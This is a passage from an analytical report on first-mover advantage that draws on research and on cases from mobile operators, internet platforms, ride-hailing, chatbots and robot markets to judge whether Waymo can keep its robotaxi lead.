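| Market leads | Slow | Fast | Sewing machines | A lasting lead is possible with enough production, marketing and distribution |
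| Technology leads | Fast | Slow | Digital cameras | A lead is unlikely, even in the short term |
| Rough waters | Fast | Fast | Personal computers | A lasting lead is unlikely, but a quick entry and exit may pay |

Estimates of how often pioneers keep their lead depend heavily on which firm is counted as first. Singer led the sewing-machine market for generations, but Golder and Tellis date its entry to 1851, two years after four other firms had started selling machines. They found that pioneers failed in 67 percent of durable-goods categories, such as appliances, but in only 28 percent of nondurable-goods categories, such as food and soap. They attribute the difference to faster technological change in durables.

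### The test in European mobile phones

Gomez and colleagues, including Lanzolla, tested the argument on 65 mobile-phone operators in 19 European countries between 1998 and 2008. Entry dates are unusually clear in this industry, and all the operators went through the same change from second-generation (2G) to third-generation (3G) networks. The researchers defined the pioneer in each country as the first operator to enter, or the first two if they entered within six months of each other. They tracked each operator's share of subscribers and its profit margin before interest, tax and depreciation.

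Pioneers stayed ahead on both measures throughout the period, but their lead shrank.

| | 1999 | 2003 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneers' average profit margin | 37% | 42% | 39% |
| Followers' average profit margin | 4% | 24% | 28% |
| Pioneers' average market share | 50% | 43% | 41% |
| Followers' average market share | 24% | 22% | 24% |

These averages can't show that 3G caused the change. The gap in profit margins fell from 33 percentage points to 17 by 2003, when only one of the operators had adopted 3G, and then to 11 by 2008. Most of the narrowing therefore came before 3G spread, probably because newer operators' start-up losses were shrinking.

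The researchers isolated the effect of 3G with a statistical model that controlled for each operator's previous results, the number of competitors and lasting differences between firms. The model therefore estimated only the advantage that pioneers added in each period. The arrival of 3G reduced the estimated advantage in profit margin from 4.4 percentage points to 1.6. The estimated advantage in market share fell much less, from 1.39 points to 1.27, and the evidence for that decline was weaker. Both advantages shrank but remained, although UCLA Anderson Review writes that they disappeared with 3G. *The erosion of pioneer advantage in the European mobile telecommunications industry* (Fernández and Usero, 2007) also found that early entrants had an advantage, based on data from 1993 to 2005.

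Faster market growth reduced the pioneers' advantage in market share but had no clear effect on their advantage in profit. However, two studies that Lieberman and Montgomery describe, one covering 4,480 firms in China, found that pioneers did better on market share in fast-growing industries. The evidence that rapid growth threatens pioneers is therefore weaker than the evidence that technological change does.

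Mobile phones are also a favorable setting for pioneers. Each country had only two to five operators, and few entered or left during the decade. A robotaxi pioneer could face more competitors, and it may not get a new technology at the same time as they do.

### Where driverless cars fit

Driverless cars fit most obviously in the "rough waters" category, alongside personal computers, because Waymo's rides have grown quickly and companies still disagree about basic design, such as whether a car needs lidar. If this is right, Waymo's early start alone is unlikely to preserve its lead.

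But the market may be growing more slowly than it seems. Robotaxi rides are a new product that has grown fast from almost nothing, but they are also a new way of supplying taxi rides, which people have bought for more than a century. If the relevant market is ride-hailing as a whole, driverless cars move to the "technology leads" category, where a pioneer's prospects are even worse.

The pace of technology is harder to judge, because its effect depends on whether new methods replace Waymo's knowledge or add to it. If Tesla's camera-only cars became as safe as Waymo's and cost much less, much of what Waymo has learned about lidar would lose its value. Waymo would be better off if AI improved in ways that every company could build into its existing cars, because it could adopt the improvements as quickly as its rivals. The mobile-phone pioneers similarly adopted 3G at about the same time as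 their followers. They stayed ahead, but their profit advantage shrank.

Driverless technology could also start to change more slowly. Lieberman and Montgomery note that this often happens as a market matures, which makes it easier for whichever firm is ahead at that point to keep its lead. Driverless cars would then be in the "market leads" situation, where a pioneer needs production capacity and distribution. Tesla, a follower, already has car factories, so this situation could favor it as much as Waymo.

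A pioneer is also easier to overtake when most customers agree on what makes a product better, because a rival with a better product can appeal to nearly all of them. Most passengers probably want a ride that is safe, cheap and quick to arrive. Waymo would be harder to overtake if passengers had strong and lasting preferences for different kinds of service.

### Early entry or a stronger company?

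Lieberman has become more skeptical about pioneering. In a 2012 chapter, he and Montgomery called first-mover advantages "fairly common" in market share. In 2026, he told UCLA Anderson Review that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", because so many disappear, and that researchers then overlook them. He still thinks being first helps in some circumstances, and that a small start-up has no good alternative to pioneering a market or a niche. He also thinks luck plays a larger role than researchers like to admit.

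He once tried to measure the advantage himself, using internet companies of the 1990s. He gave up because he couldn't settle basic questions, such as whether a firm that entered two days after another was also a first mover.

Even with better records, it would still be hard to tell whether entering early causes success, because pioneers may have been stronger firms to begin with. In the disk-drive industry, for example, only pioneers with strong technical abilities benefited from entering early. Success can also help a firm enter early, as it did for Samsung, whose early profits on each generation of memory chips helped it to be first with the next.

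Comparing pioneers with followers of similar strength can hide part of the benefit of entering early. In one of the PIMS studies, the market-share advantage vanished after the researchers accounted for product quality, price, advertising and the number of competitors. The pioneers may have been better companies to begin with, or early entry may have given them time to improve their products, in which case the better quality was one of the benefits of being first. Boulding and Christen handle the problem by treating the date of entry as a choice that depends on the firm, and they find strong support for doing so.

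Any benefits Waymo gets only from starting early should fade as followers gain experience. It would still have Alphabet's money and engineers, but Tesla and Amazon also have plenty of both.

Cruise was ahead of Waymo in San Francisco, but Cruise is gone and Waymo has no paid competition there, so the order of entry into that city did not decide the outcome. The comparison is rough, because Waymo had already run a driverless service in Phoenix for more than a year when Cruise opened. Waymo's success in San Francisco could reflect either a stronger company or its earlier start in Phoenix.

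## What happened to early leaders among internet platforms?

Early leaders among internet platforms have a mixed record, even though many had network effects, which people often expect to make a lead last. AltaVista, Friendster and MySpace all lost to later rivals within about five years, while eBay and Amazon have led parts of American online shopping since the 1990s. The closest precedent for robotaxis is Uber, which still leads in the United States but withdrew from China and Southeast Asia.

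### Search engines and social networks

Yahoo began in 1994 as a directory of websites that people sorted by hand. In December 1995, Digital Equipment Corporation launched AltaVista, which searched the full text of millions of pages and quickly became one of the most popular search engines. Google, a late entrant founded in 1998, ranked a page higher if many other important pages linked to it, which gave noticeably better results than matching words alone.

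Yahoo and AltaVista users could easily switch to a rival. A search engine doesn't become more useful to people when their friends use it, and trying Google only meant typing a different address. Both companies were also busy turning their home pages into portals with news, shopping and email. In 2000 Yahoo hired Google to supply its search results, and by the time it switched to its own technology in 2004, Google was handling more American searches than Yahoo. Yahoo later acquired AltaVista and closed it in 2013.

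Google's lead has lasted much longer, with help that AltaVista never had. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. By the court's figures, Google handled nearly 90 percent of American queries in 2020. The next year it paid more than $26 billion to Apple and other companies, mostly to be the default search engine on their phones and browsers. The judge also found that Google had the best search engine, so the payments explain only part of its lead.

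Friendster and MySpace both lost early leads among social networks, even though network effects should protect a social network better than a search engine, since people join to reach their friends. Friendster opened in 2003 and lost its American users because the site slowed as it grew, until a page could take 40 seconds to load. MySpace started later that year and by 2006 was the most visited website in the United States. The traffic-measurement firm Hitwise estimated that MySpace had 67 percent of American visits to social networks in September 2008 and Facebook had 20 percent. A year later MySpace had 30 percent and Facebook had 59 percent.

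Facebook got around MySpace's network effect by starting with small groups. It opened at Harvard in February 2004, spread from college to college, and admitted the general public only in September 2006. A student needed only classmates to move, not all of MySpace's users. Joining was free, and people could keep their MySpace accounts while they tried it. Once some members of a group of friends had moved, the network effect drew the rest to Facebook.

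### Online marketplaces

eBay opened in September 1995 and held off much larger companies. Yahoo started a free auction site in 1998 and Amazon opened one in 1999, but eBay's network effect kept its buyers and sellers from leaving. Sellers also had ratings from past buyers that they couldn't take elsewhere. This network effect covered the whole country, since a buyer in Ohio could bid on a camera in Oregon. Yahoo closed its American auctions in 2007.

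The same effect kept eBay from succeeding in Japan. Yahoo Japan began holding auctions in September 1999, about five months before eBay arrived. When eBay left in 2002, it had about 3 percent of the market.

China is a better test of whether a leader can lose, because eBay bought the leading auction site there, EachNet. It bought a third of the company in 2002 and the rest in 2003. In May 2003, the Chinese company Alibaba launched a competitor, Taobao. According to widely quoted estimates, Taobao's market share rose from 8 percent in 2003 to 59 percent in 2005, while eBay's fell from 79 percent to 36 percent. eBay closed its Chinese site at the end of 2006.

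Taobao charged sellers nothing, while eBay charged them fees. Taobao also let buyers and sellers chat before a sale, and its payment service, Alipay, held the buyer's money until the goods arrived, which mattered because few people in China trusted online sellers. In 2004, eBay moved EachNet's users onto its global website, which made the service slower and less familiar. But Taobao didn't have to win over many of eBay's customers. The number of Chinese internet users more than doubled between the end of 2002 and the end of 2006, so most of the people who would eventually shop online had not yet chosen a site.

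Amazon opened in July 1995, after other online booksellers. It built its lead in American online retail by investing in warehouses, opening its site to other sellers in 2000, and introducing Prime in 2005. Prime members pay in advance for fast delivery, so they have a reason to keep ordering from Amazon. The research firm eMarketer estimated that Amazon had about 38 percent of American online retail sales in 2022 and eBay had 3.5 percent. eBay still leads in online auctions, but most shoppers came to prefer buying new goods at a fixed price.

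### Why ride-hailing networks are local

In the 2019 article *Why Some Platforms Thrive … and Others Don't*, the Harvard Business School researchers Zhu and Iansiti set out to explain why network effects protect some platforms and not others. They consider five properties, which Martin lists in *Why some platforms thrive and others don't*: the strength of the network effects, clustering, multi-homing, the risk that users will deal with each other directly, and links to other networks. Clustering and multi-homing matter most for ride-hailing.

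A network is clustered if each user cares about only a small part of it. A rider in Boston wants many Uber drivers nearby and gains nothing from drivers in Chicago, so a challenger to Uber can start in one city. Airbnb is different because travelers care about the number of hosts in the cities they plan to visit. A serious challenger to Airbnb would therefore have to attract hosts and travelers around the world, according to a passage from the 2019 article reprinted by the email-marketing company SwiftERM.

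To do so, it needs enough drivers in that city to keep waits tolerable. It can get them by paying bonuses to people who already drive for Uber, then attract riders with discounts. The leader can match the discounts, but this costs it more because it has more customers. Suppose the leader gives 80,000 rides a day in the city and the new company gives 20,000. A $2 discount on every ride costs the new company $40,000 a day, but the leader would have to spend $160,000 to match it. If the new company has enough money, it can then do the same in the next city.

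Iansiti and Zhu (2018), in *Network Structures and Entry into Platform Markets*, modeled an established platform that serves several markets and a newcomer that wants to enter one of them. The more buyers traveled between markets, the less incentive the established platform had to fight the newcomer. One plausible reason is that visitors often know only the established service, so in a price war the established platform would give discounts to customers it would have kept anyway. According to the published version, *Network Interconnectivity and Entry into Platform Markets* (2021), a newcomer may even choose not to advertise to travelers so that the established platform has less reason to respond.

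A small fleet also does better if it stays in one region. *Strategic Dispatching Equilibrium under Competition in Multi-Regional Ride-Hailing Markets* (Chen and Geroliminis, 2026) models two companies competing in two regions. In the model, the smaller company tended to concentrate its cars in one region and served both only after its share of all cars passed a threshold. Tesla has concentrated its robotaxis in Texas and Florida, which fits this result, although state rules could also explain it.

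Whether a newcomer can survive after it enters is less clear. In 2019, MIT Sloan Management Review's *All Platforms Are Not Equal* argued that a ride-hailing service can be viable in a large city with less than 20 percent of the market, and named Juno and Via as local threats to Uber in New York. Juno closed that year, blaming city regulations, and Via ended its public service in the city in 2021, which suggests that the article was too optimistic. Both had entered one of the world's largest ride-hailing markets easily enough, but only Lyft remained as a large competitor to Uber.

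### Uber against Lyft

Uber began in San Francisco in 2010 by letting people order licensed limousines with an app. Two other San Francisco companies, Sidecar and Lyft, introduced rides with ordinary people in their own cars in 2012, and Uber copied them the next year. Uber pioneered ordering a car by app but was a fast follower in the kind of service that made the industry large. Sidecar, which had raised far less money than Uber, closed at the end of 2015.

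Lyft survived and for a while gained market share quickly. According to its 2019 IPO prospectus, its share of American ride-hailing rose from 22 percent in December 2016 to 39 percent two years later. Part of the gain came from Uber's scandals in 2017, which led to a campaign urging people to delete the Uber app. Lyft's position varied by city, as the local-network argument predicts. Planetizen's *An Uber-Lyft Duopoly Could Benefit Customers* (2017) reported that Lyft had made its largest gains on the West Coast and had 45 percent of the market in Portland, Oregon.

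Lyft's gains did not last. By early 2024, Uber had about three quarters of the American ride-hailing market and Lyft had the rest, according to card-spending data from the research firm Bloomberg Second Measure. The two sources measure share differently, so the exact size of Lyft's decline is uncertain. Harvard Business Review's *Are You Missing Growth Opportunities for Your Platform?* reports that over five years Uber's revenue grew from $13 billion to $37 billion, while Lyft's grew from $3.6 billion to $4.4 billion. These figures overstate the difference between their ride-hailing businesses, because Uber had expanded into food delivery and other services while Lyft had stayed mostly with rides.

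Uber has kept its lead in the United States for more than a decade against a competitor with nearly identical technology. But the lead was expensive, as Uber spent years subsidizing rides and drivers and did not report an annual operating profit until 2023.

### Uber's exits from China and Southeast Asia

Uber was the world's best-known ride-hailing company when it opened in China in 2014, but Didi and Kuaidi had both started there in 2012. Those two merged in 2015. Uber's chief executive said in early 2016 that the company was losing $1 billion a year in China, and that August Uber sold its Chinese business to Didi for a stake of about 18 percent in Didi. Zhu and Iansiti write that Didi reached 25 million trips a day in 2016, more than all the world's other ride-hailing companies combined, and then began to improve its margins by cutting subsidies.

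Didi's lead soon attracted another competitor, Meituan, which cost it money but did not displace it. Meituan, a Chinese company known for food delivery, could offer rides to the millions of customers already on its app. It opened in Shanghai in March 2018, charged drivers a much lower commission than Didi, and said within days that it had a third of the city's rides. Didi retaliated by starting a food-delivery service. Meituan soon stopped expanding to new cities, and in 2019 it began offering other companies' cars through its app instead.

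Uber's experience in Southeast Asia was similar. Grab launched in Malaysia in 2012 with 40 drivers, before Uber reached Singapore in 2013. Howard Yu's *For Some Platforms, Network Effects Are No Match for Local Know-How* describes Grab as late to ride-hailing because Uber was already established in the United States. Grab adapted faster than Uber to local habits. It accepted cash when many riders had no credit card, and it offered motorcycle taxis in congested cities. In March 2018 Uber sold its business in the region to Grab for a 27.5 percent stake in Grab.

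Uber's early start in America helped it little in Shanghai or Jakarta, because its American drivers could not shorten anyone's wait there. Uber had better-known software and plenty of money, but its rivals had also raised billions of dollars. Uber failed as an operator in both markets, though it left with shares worth billions.

Buying out a competitor gave Grab more power over prices. Singapore's competition authority found that effective fares rose by 10 to 15 percent after Grab bought Uber's business, as Grab reduced its discounts and driver incentives. Grab then had about 80 percent of the market, but Gojek, an Indonesian company, entered Singapore before the end of that year.

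### How multi-homing weakens the leader

Clustering lets a rival enter one city, and multi-homing, where drivers work for more than one company, lets it do so quickly. Platform Papers' *The Hidden Cost of Platform Diversification* notes that Uber cannot forbid its drivers to work for Lyft. A driver can keep both apps open and take whichever trip comes first, so a newcomer can offer rides without first persuading drivers to give up Uber. It can use many of the same cars as the leader, and a passenger who compares the two apps may find little difference in waiting time.

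Passengers get faster pickups when some drivers are idle nearby, so a platform may want to pay drivers enough to keep a few waiting. If those drivers also work for a rival, part of the benefit goes to the rival. In a model by the economists Bryan and Gans, when drivers and passengers all use both platforms, neither platform pays to keep any drivers idle, so the leader can't set itself apart with a larger pool of waiting cars.

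*Dynamics of the Ride-Sourcing Market* (2023) likewise concludes that multi-homing makes it extremely hard for a platform to gain and hold market share, so companies rely on discounts and driver bonuses. In research reviewed in *Competitive ride-sourcing market with a third-party integrator* (2020), a single driver could earn more by working for two platforms, but no driver was better off if all of them did it. The same paper studies apps that let a passenger request a car from several companies at once. Map services in China offer this, so passengers don't even have to open a second app.

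Multi-homing can help a leader, too. Uber reported in May 2021 that it had 22 percent fewer active drivers than a year earlier. Khatkar's *Multi-Homing on Heterogeneous Taxi Hail Modes* describes how Uber responded in March 2022 by adding New York's yellow taxis to its app. The taxis could still pick up passengers on the street, so Uber gained cars without recruiting their drivers away from a competitor.

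There is also direct evidence that a bigger network is more efficient. In *Competing Platforms and Transport Equilibrium*, Rosaia (2024) combined data on two large platforms in New York with a model of where drivers and passengers are. When the platforms keep separate networks, the nearest driver may be on the other app, so a more distant one has to make the trip. Rosaia estimated that this wasted 15 percent of driver hours, and that the platforms' power over prices wasted another 9 percent. The final version, published in 2025, estimated that a merger would reduce traffic by 8 percent but raise prices by 4 percent. Combining networks would bring substantial efficiency gains, but the smaller platform had survived without them for years.

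### ChatGPT and its rivals

Chatbots are a recent case of rivals catching up with a pioneer's technology. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and had no comparable competitor for several months. Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, and Anthropic's Claude followed in March 2023. ChatGPT still received more than three quarters of visits to the main chatbot websites in early 2025, but its share then dropped sharply. The figures below are Similarweb's web traffic estimates, compiled in Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). They cover seven chatbots and exclude mobile apps.

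| Share of web visits | February 2025 | October 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76.5% | 73.1% | 64.5% | 54.7% | 56.6% |
| Gemini | 5.6% | 14.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% | 24.7% |
| Claude | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 8.2% | 11.7% |

ChatGPT's share has also fallen by other measures. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), which counts unique users of both apps and websites, found that ChatGPT fell below half of the market in March 2026. By May it had 46.4 percent, Gemini 27.7 percent and Claude 10.3 percent (TechRadar, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, 2026). The smaller companies' shares are less certain. Fortune (2026) cited app data that put the chatbot Grok's share at 15.2 percent early in the year, while Similarweb's data showed it with only 3.5 percent of web visits in January.

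ChatGPT lost share without losing much traffic. It received 6.17 billion web visits in October 2025 and 6.05 billion a year later. Over that year, Gemini and Claude together gained about 2.5 billion monthly visits, slightly more than the growth of all seven chatbots combined. As with Taobao, the followers grew mainly by winning new business. Some users must have switched, but the number can't be determined from visit totals.

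Most people weren't comparing chatbots when the decline began. Moore and Moore (2025) report in *State of Consumer AI 2025* that for most of 2025, fewer than 10 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another major company's chatbot. Habit therefore kept many users in place, although they were free to leave. Google overcame that habit by putting Gemini in products people already used. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) attributes Gemini's growth to Google's search engine, Android phones and office software, and Claude's to deliberate adoption by programmers and other heavy users.

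ChatGPT's decline has also stopped, at least for now. Its web share reached a low of 53.7 percent in May 2026 and has since recovered slightly, while Gemini's has fallen for four months. Four years after its launch, ChatGPT is still by far the largest chatbot, but its lead is much smaller. Robotaxi market shares should change more slowly, because a chatbot company can serve millions of new users within weeks, while a robotaxi company has to build and maintain a car for every few dozen daily rides.

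### When early leads lasted

Early internet platforms stayed ahead longest where something besides habit kept customers or suppliers from using a rival. A robotaxi service has some of these protections, but not the ones that helped eBay and Amazon most.

| What protected the leader | Example | Does a robotaxi service have it? |
|---|---|---|
| A network effect across the whole market | eBay in the United States | Mostly no, because waiting times depend on the cars in each city |
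| Customers with a reason to stay | Amazon Prime | No, unless companies introduce something similar |
| Suppliers that can't easily serve a rival | eBay's sellers, who would lose their ratings | Yes, if the company controls its own cars |
| Control of how customers reach the service | Google's default placement on phones | Partly, since Waymo has its own app but also sells some rides through Uber |
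| Rivals with less money | Uber against Sidecar | No, because Tesla and Amazon can afford long losses |

The largest difference between Waymo and Uber is that Waymo owns its cars. Lyft could recruit Uber's drivers, but Tesla can't use Waymo's cars. A new robotaxi company has to pay for its whole fleet before it can match the leader's waiting times, which makes entering a city slower and more expensive than it was for Lyft or Meituan. But Waymo also has to pay for the cars it adds as it grows. Uber could add thousands of cars by signing up their owners, and more riders helped attract more drivers. In a robotaxi service, more riders lead to more cars only if the company decides to buy them, so a rival willing to spend more can build a larger fleet before it has the riders to fill it.

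Google overtook AltaVista and Taobao overtook eBay by offering a clearly better or cheaper service, but we can't tell from these cases whether any rival will do the same to Waymo. If Tesla or Zoox only matches Waymo's service, the American market is likely to look more like Uber and Lyft's than eBay's. Waymo could keep most of the rides in cities where it already has many cars, but a rival with enough money could enter any of those cities and limit what Waymo can charge.

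## What happened to early leaders in other robot markets?

Early leaders in robot markets have had very different results. iRobot, which made robot vacuums popular, went bankrupt in December 2025, while Intuitive Surgical has led surgical robots for more than two decades. DJI overtook the first sellers of camera drones and then kept its lead. Universal Robots and Boston Dynamics are still in business, but they face much cheaper Chinese machines. Unlike the internet platforms, all these companies had to design and build a machine that rivals could buy and take apart.

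### Robot vacuums

The Swedish appliance maker Electrolux sold a robot vacuum in 2001, a year before iRobot launched the Roomba. The Roomba was much cheaper and soon dominated the market, so iRobot was an early leader in Golder and Tellis's sense, though not strictly the pioneer. In February 2017, iRobot told investors that it had created the category and become the market leader "with first mover advantage" (iRobot, 2017).

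The market shares in the table come from iRobot's *Investor Presentation* (2021), which counts only robots costing more than $200. This probably overstates iRobot's share of the whole market, because many of its rivals sold cheaper models.

| Year | iRobot's revenue | iRobot's share of world spending on robots over $200 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $661 million | 64% |
| 2017 | $884 million | 62% |
| 2018 | $1,093 million | 52% |
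| 2019 | $1,214 million | 52% |
| 2020 | $1,430 million | 46% |
| 2021 | $1,565 million | Not available |
| 2022 | $1,183 million | Not available |
| 2023 | $891 million | Not available |
| 2024 | $682 million | Not available |

iRobot's revenue more than doubled between 2016 and 2020 even as its market share fell, because the market grew faster than the company did. Anyone watching only sales would have seen no problem until 2022, when iRobot (2023) reported a 24 percent drop. By the first quarter of 2025, IDC's *Chinese Brands Suck Up More Market Share in the Smart Vacuum Segment* (2025) put iRobot fifth in the world, with 9.3 percent of units shipped. That figure counts robots of every price, so it isn't directly comparable with the 46 percent of 2020, but the decline was clearly steep.

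iRobot also became less profitable. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making and delivering its products, was 48 percent in 2016. In the last quarter of 2024 it was 9.5 percent, according to iRobot (2025).

Rivals overtook iRobot partly through navigation. Early Roombas wandered around a room without a map. Neato, another American company, sold vacuums that mapped a home with a laser, and for years almost no other company did, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Neato BotVac Connected*. When iRobot introduced mapping in 2015, it used a camera, which, unlike a laser scanner, needs light to recognize features of the room. In 2016 the Chinese start-up Roborock built a laser-guided vacuum for the electronics company Xiaomi that sold in China for about $250, while the Roomba with a camera cost $900.

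IDC's *The Rise of Chinese Smart Vacuum Giants* (2025) attributes iRobot's decline to its long resistance to lidar, its high prices, and the later effects of debt and tariffs. Adopting lidar early did not save Neato, whose owner closed it in 2023. By then, Roborock, Ecovacs and others were selling lidar-guided robots at lower prices.

iRobot was also slow to combine vacuuming and mopping. It had sold a separate mopping robot since 2005, and in 2017 its chief executive, Colin Angle, said it had a first-mover advantage in that category too. Yet it did not release a robot that did both jobs until 2022, more than five years after its Chinese rivals adopted lidar and automatic mop washing, according to Jiemian's *iRobot files for Chapter 11 as Chinese contract manufacturer takes control*. Its best models then cost roughly three times as much as similar Chinese ones.

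iRobot's patents, data and customer base did not protect it from rivals, though the company had expected them to. In a 2021 presentation, iRobot called its position "defendable" and listed more than 1,500 patents, 15 million internet-connected robots and about 11 million customers who had agreed to receive messages from the company. Rivals found ways around the patents or designed different products. Even with data from millions of homes, iRobot's robots did not navigate better than those of a competitor with a better sensor. Customers could switch easily because a new robot can map a home in a run or two.

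*‘It’s a cage match’* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Angle told a podcast the main cause was instead a new kind of competitor, the Chinese fast follower with a protected home market. iRobot's own figures give this some support. Spending on robot vacuums over $200 in China rose from about $280 million in 2016 to $930 million in 2020, when iRobot made almost none of those sales. Chinese companies could therefore grow large at home before challenging iRobot abroad.

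iRobot also lost customers in Europe, which a protected home market doesn't explain. It had 55 percent of the market in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2019 (iRobot, 2020, *Investor Presentation*). By 2024 it had about 16 percent in that region's key markets, according to its chief financial officer's sworn statement to the bankruptcy court (Wong, 2025, *Declaration of Karian Wong in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions*). Its brand lasted much longer in the United States and Japan, where it still had about 42 percent and 65 percent of the market, though it was losing share even in Japan.

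Angle also blames regulators for blocking a rescue. Amazon agreed to buy iRobot for $1.7 billion in August 2022, then cut its offer to $1.4 billion the following July, when iRobot borrowed $200 million to keep operating during the review. The European Commission objected that Amazon could hide or delist rival vacuums in its store, according to Fortune (2024). The companies dropped the deal in January 2024. Amazon's money and control of distribution might well have kept iRobot alive. But iRobot's share had been falling for years before the deal, so the failed deal can't explain how the company lost its lead.

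iRobot's main manufacturer, Shenzhen-based Picea, eventually took over the company. Picea had built more than 20 million robot vacuums, according to WBUR (2025), and also works with the competing brands Shark and Anker. When iRobot ran short of cash in late 2025, it stopped making scheduled payments to Picea. Picea then bought iRobot's secured debt of about $190 million from funds affiliated with the investment firm Carlyle and exchanged it, along with $74 million in unpaid bills, for all the shares in the reorganized company. iRobot designed its own robots but left the manufacturing to others, so much of the production experience ended up with a supplier that also served its rivals.

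The brand survived. In July 2026 iRobot launched five new Roombas in the United States for $1,000 or less each, and the top model has lidar (Davis, 2026, *iRobot Debuts Five Self-Emptying Roombas, Most Under $1,000*).

Roborock is now the best-placed of the followers. It reported a net profit of nearly 10 percent of revenue for the first half of the year (Roborock, 2026), compared with about 6 percent for iRobot in 2016. Its lead is not secure, though. IDC ranked it first for the half-year, but another Chinese company, Dreame, led in the first quarter, according to *Dreame tops global robot vacuum rankings in Q1 2026* (Mitchell, 2026).

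Robot lawn mowers are going through a similar change. Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of garden equipment, sold one of the first in 1995, and for decades most models needed a wire buried around the lawn. Newer mowers navigate by satellite, camera or lidar instead. IDC's *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026) found that shipments of these wire-free mowers nearly tripled in 2025, reaching two thirds of the market, while sales of the older kind fell by a tenth. The six largest wire-free brands are all Chinese.

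### Camera drones

A follower can build a longer lead than the pioneers had, as DJI did in drones. In 2010, the French company Parrot began selling the AR.Drone, a small quadcopter controlled by an iPhone. In the United States, 3D Robotics grew out of an online community of hobbyists who built their own drones. DJI, founded in Shenzhen in 2006, first made flight controllers, the electronics that keep a drone stable. In January 2013, it released the Phantom, a drone that came ready to fly.

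Most buyers wanted a drone to take good pictures from the air. This requires a gimbal, a motorized mount that keeps the camera level while the drone tilts. DJI's first Phantom carried a customer's own GoPro, but by 2014 the company was selling a model with its own camera and gimbal. DJI had released four generations of the Phantom by March 2016, and that September it introduced the Mavic Pro, which folded small enough to fit in a bag.

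In 2015, 3D Robotics tried to match DJI with a drone called the Solo. The Solo relied on a GoPro camera, and its gimbal arrived late. DJI cut the price of its Phantom. 3D Robotics had ordered far more drones than it could sell. It stopped making them in 2016 and turned to software. GoPro's own drone lasted from late 2016 to early 2018. Parrot cut its drone staff in 2017 and later dropped most of its consumer models to focus on professional and military customers.

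DJI has held most of the world drone market, with its share usually estimated at 70 percent or more. Its advantage comes from designing most of the important parts itself, making them in very large numbers close to its suppliers, and replacing its own products before a competitor does. It has no strong network effect, and a photographer can learn to fly another brand in an afternoon. iRobot had a comparable share of the robot vacuum market, but it left manufacturing to contractors and kept its camera-based navigation for years. Production scale may therefore protect a leader well if the company keeps using it to improve the product.

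Government restrictions have threatened DJI more than competitors have. The US Army told its units to stop using DJI drones in 2017, and the Commerce Department restricted exports of American technology to the company in 2020. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones. This kept future DJI products out of the American market, but models already approved could still be sold.

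These measures did not quickly produce an American replacement. Skydio, the best-known American drone maker, left the consumer market in 2023 to serve businesses, police and the military. Restrictions on a leader can give rivals an opportunity, but they still need a product that customers will buy at the price they charge.

### Surgical robots

Intuitive Surgical is the strongest example of a lasting lead in robots. Its da Vinci system lets a surgeon at a console control several robotic arms, which hold instruments inserted through small cuts. The robot makes no decisions of its own. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the system for general abdominal surgery in July 2000.

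Computer Motion, a Californian company, entered the market slightly before Intuitive. It began selling a robotic arm for holding the surgeon's camera in 1994 and also developed a full surgical robot called Zeus. The two companies sued each other over patents, then merged in 2003, and Intuitive discontinued Zeus. For the next 14 years Intuitive had no important American competitor in abdominal surgery.

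Hospitals and surgeons invested heavily in the da Vinci surgical robot. A new system usually costs well over a million dollars, and surgeons need practice on dozens of patients before they work at full speed. Teaching hospitals trained young surgeons on da Vinci because other hospitals had it, and those hospitals bought it partly because new surgeons already knew how to use it. This works like a network effect, although surgeons don't interact with one another through the machine. A hospital that switched to another system would have to retrain whole operating teams and might be left with an expensive robot it no longer used.

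Intuitive also earns money each time a surgeon uses the robot. Its instruments fit only its own machines, and a chip counts each instrument's uses and disables it after a set number of operations. Companies that refurbish the instruments have gone to court over this limit. In 2024, about $5.1 billion of Intuitive's $8.4 billion in revenue came from instruments and accessories, and only about $2 billion came from the systems themselves. The company can use this steady income to pay for new models and for technicians who keep the robots running.

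Regulation doesn't fully explain why Intuitive kept its lead in surgical robots. A rival must persuade the FDA that its robot is safe for each type of operation, but another American company, TransEnterix, got its robot through the FDA in 2017 and still sold very few. Hospitals had little reason to abandon machines they owned and knew. TransEnterix later changed its name to Asensus and in 2024 sold itself to the German instrument maker Karl Storz. Patents probably matter less than they did, because Intuitive's earliest ones have expired.

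Medtronic, one of the world's largest makers of medical devices, is a more serious challenger because it already sells staplers and other surgical tools to most hospitals. Surgeons first used its Hugo robot on a patient in 2021, and European regulators approved it that year. American regulators did not clear it until December 2025, and at first only for urology. Intuitive therefore had the American market largely to itself for 25 years.

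So far there is little sign that Medtronic has slowed Intuitive. The number of da Vinci systems in hospitals rose from about 6,700 at the end of 2021 to more than 11,000 at the end of 2025, and Intuitive's revenue reached about $10 billion in 2025. But the two companies competed mostly outside the United States during this period, so these figures provide little evidence of how American hospitals will respond to Medtronic's Hugo robot. Johnson & Johnson is also developing a surgical robot.

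Intuitive is under more pressure in China. Local companies such as MicroPort sell similar robots for less, and public hospitals there often favor domestic suppliers. Many Chinese hospitals are also buying their first surgical robot, so they have no staff to retrain or old equipment to replace. Those switching costs protect Intuitive at hospitals that already own its da Vinci robot.

### Factory arms and humanoids

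A collaborative robot, or cobot, is a light arm that can work next to people without a safety cage because it stops when it bumps into something. Universal Robots, a Danish company, sold its first one in 2008. Rethink Robotics, founded by iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks, followed in 2012 with Baxter, a friendly-looking two-armed robot. Baxter was too imprecise for many factory jobs, and Rethink closed in 2018.

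Universal Robots tried to build the kind of protection that Intuitive has. It offered free online training, and in 2016 it opened a catalog of grippers, cameras and software that other companies had designed for its arms. An engineer who knows the system has some reason to order it again. But a factory can run another brand on the next production line, and programming a simple task takes only hours or days. Chinese makers such as JAKA, Aubo and Dobot now sell comparable arms, often for less than half the price.

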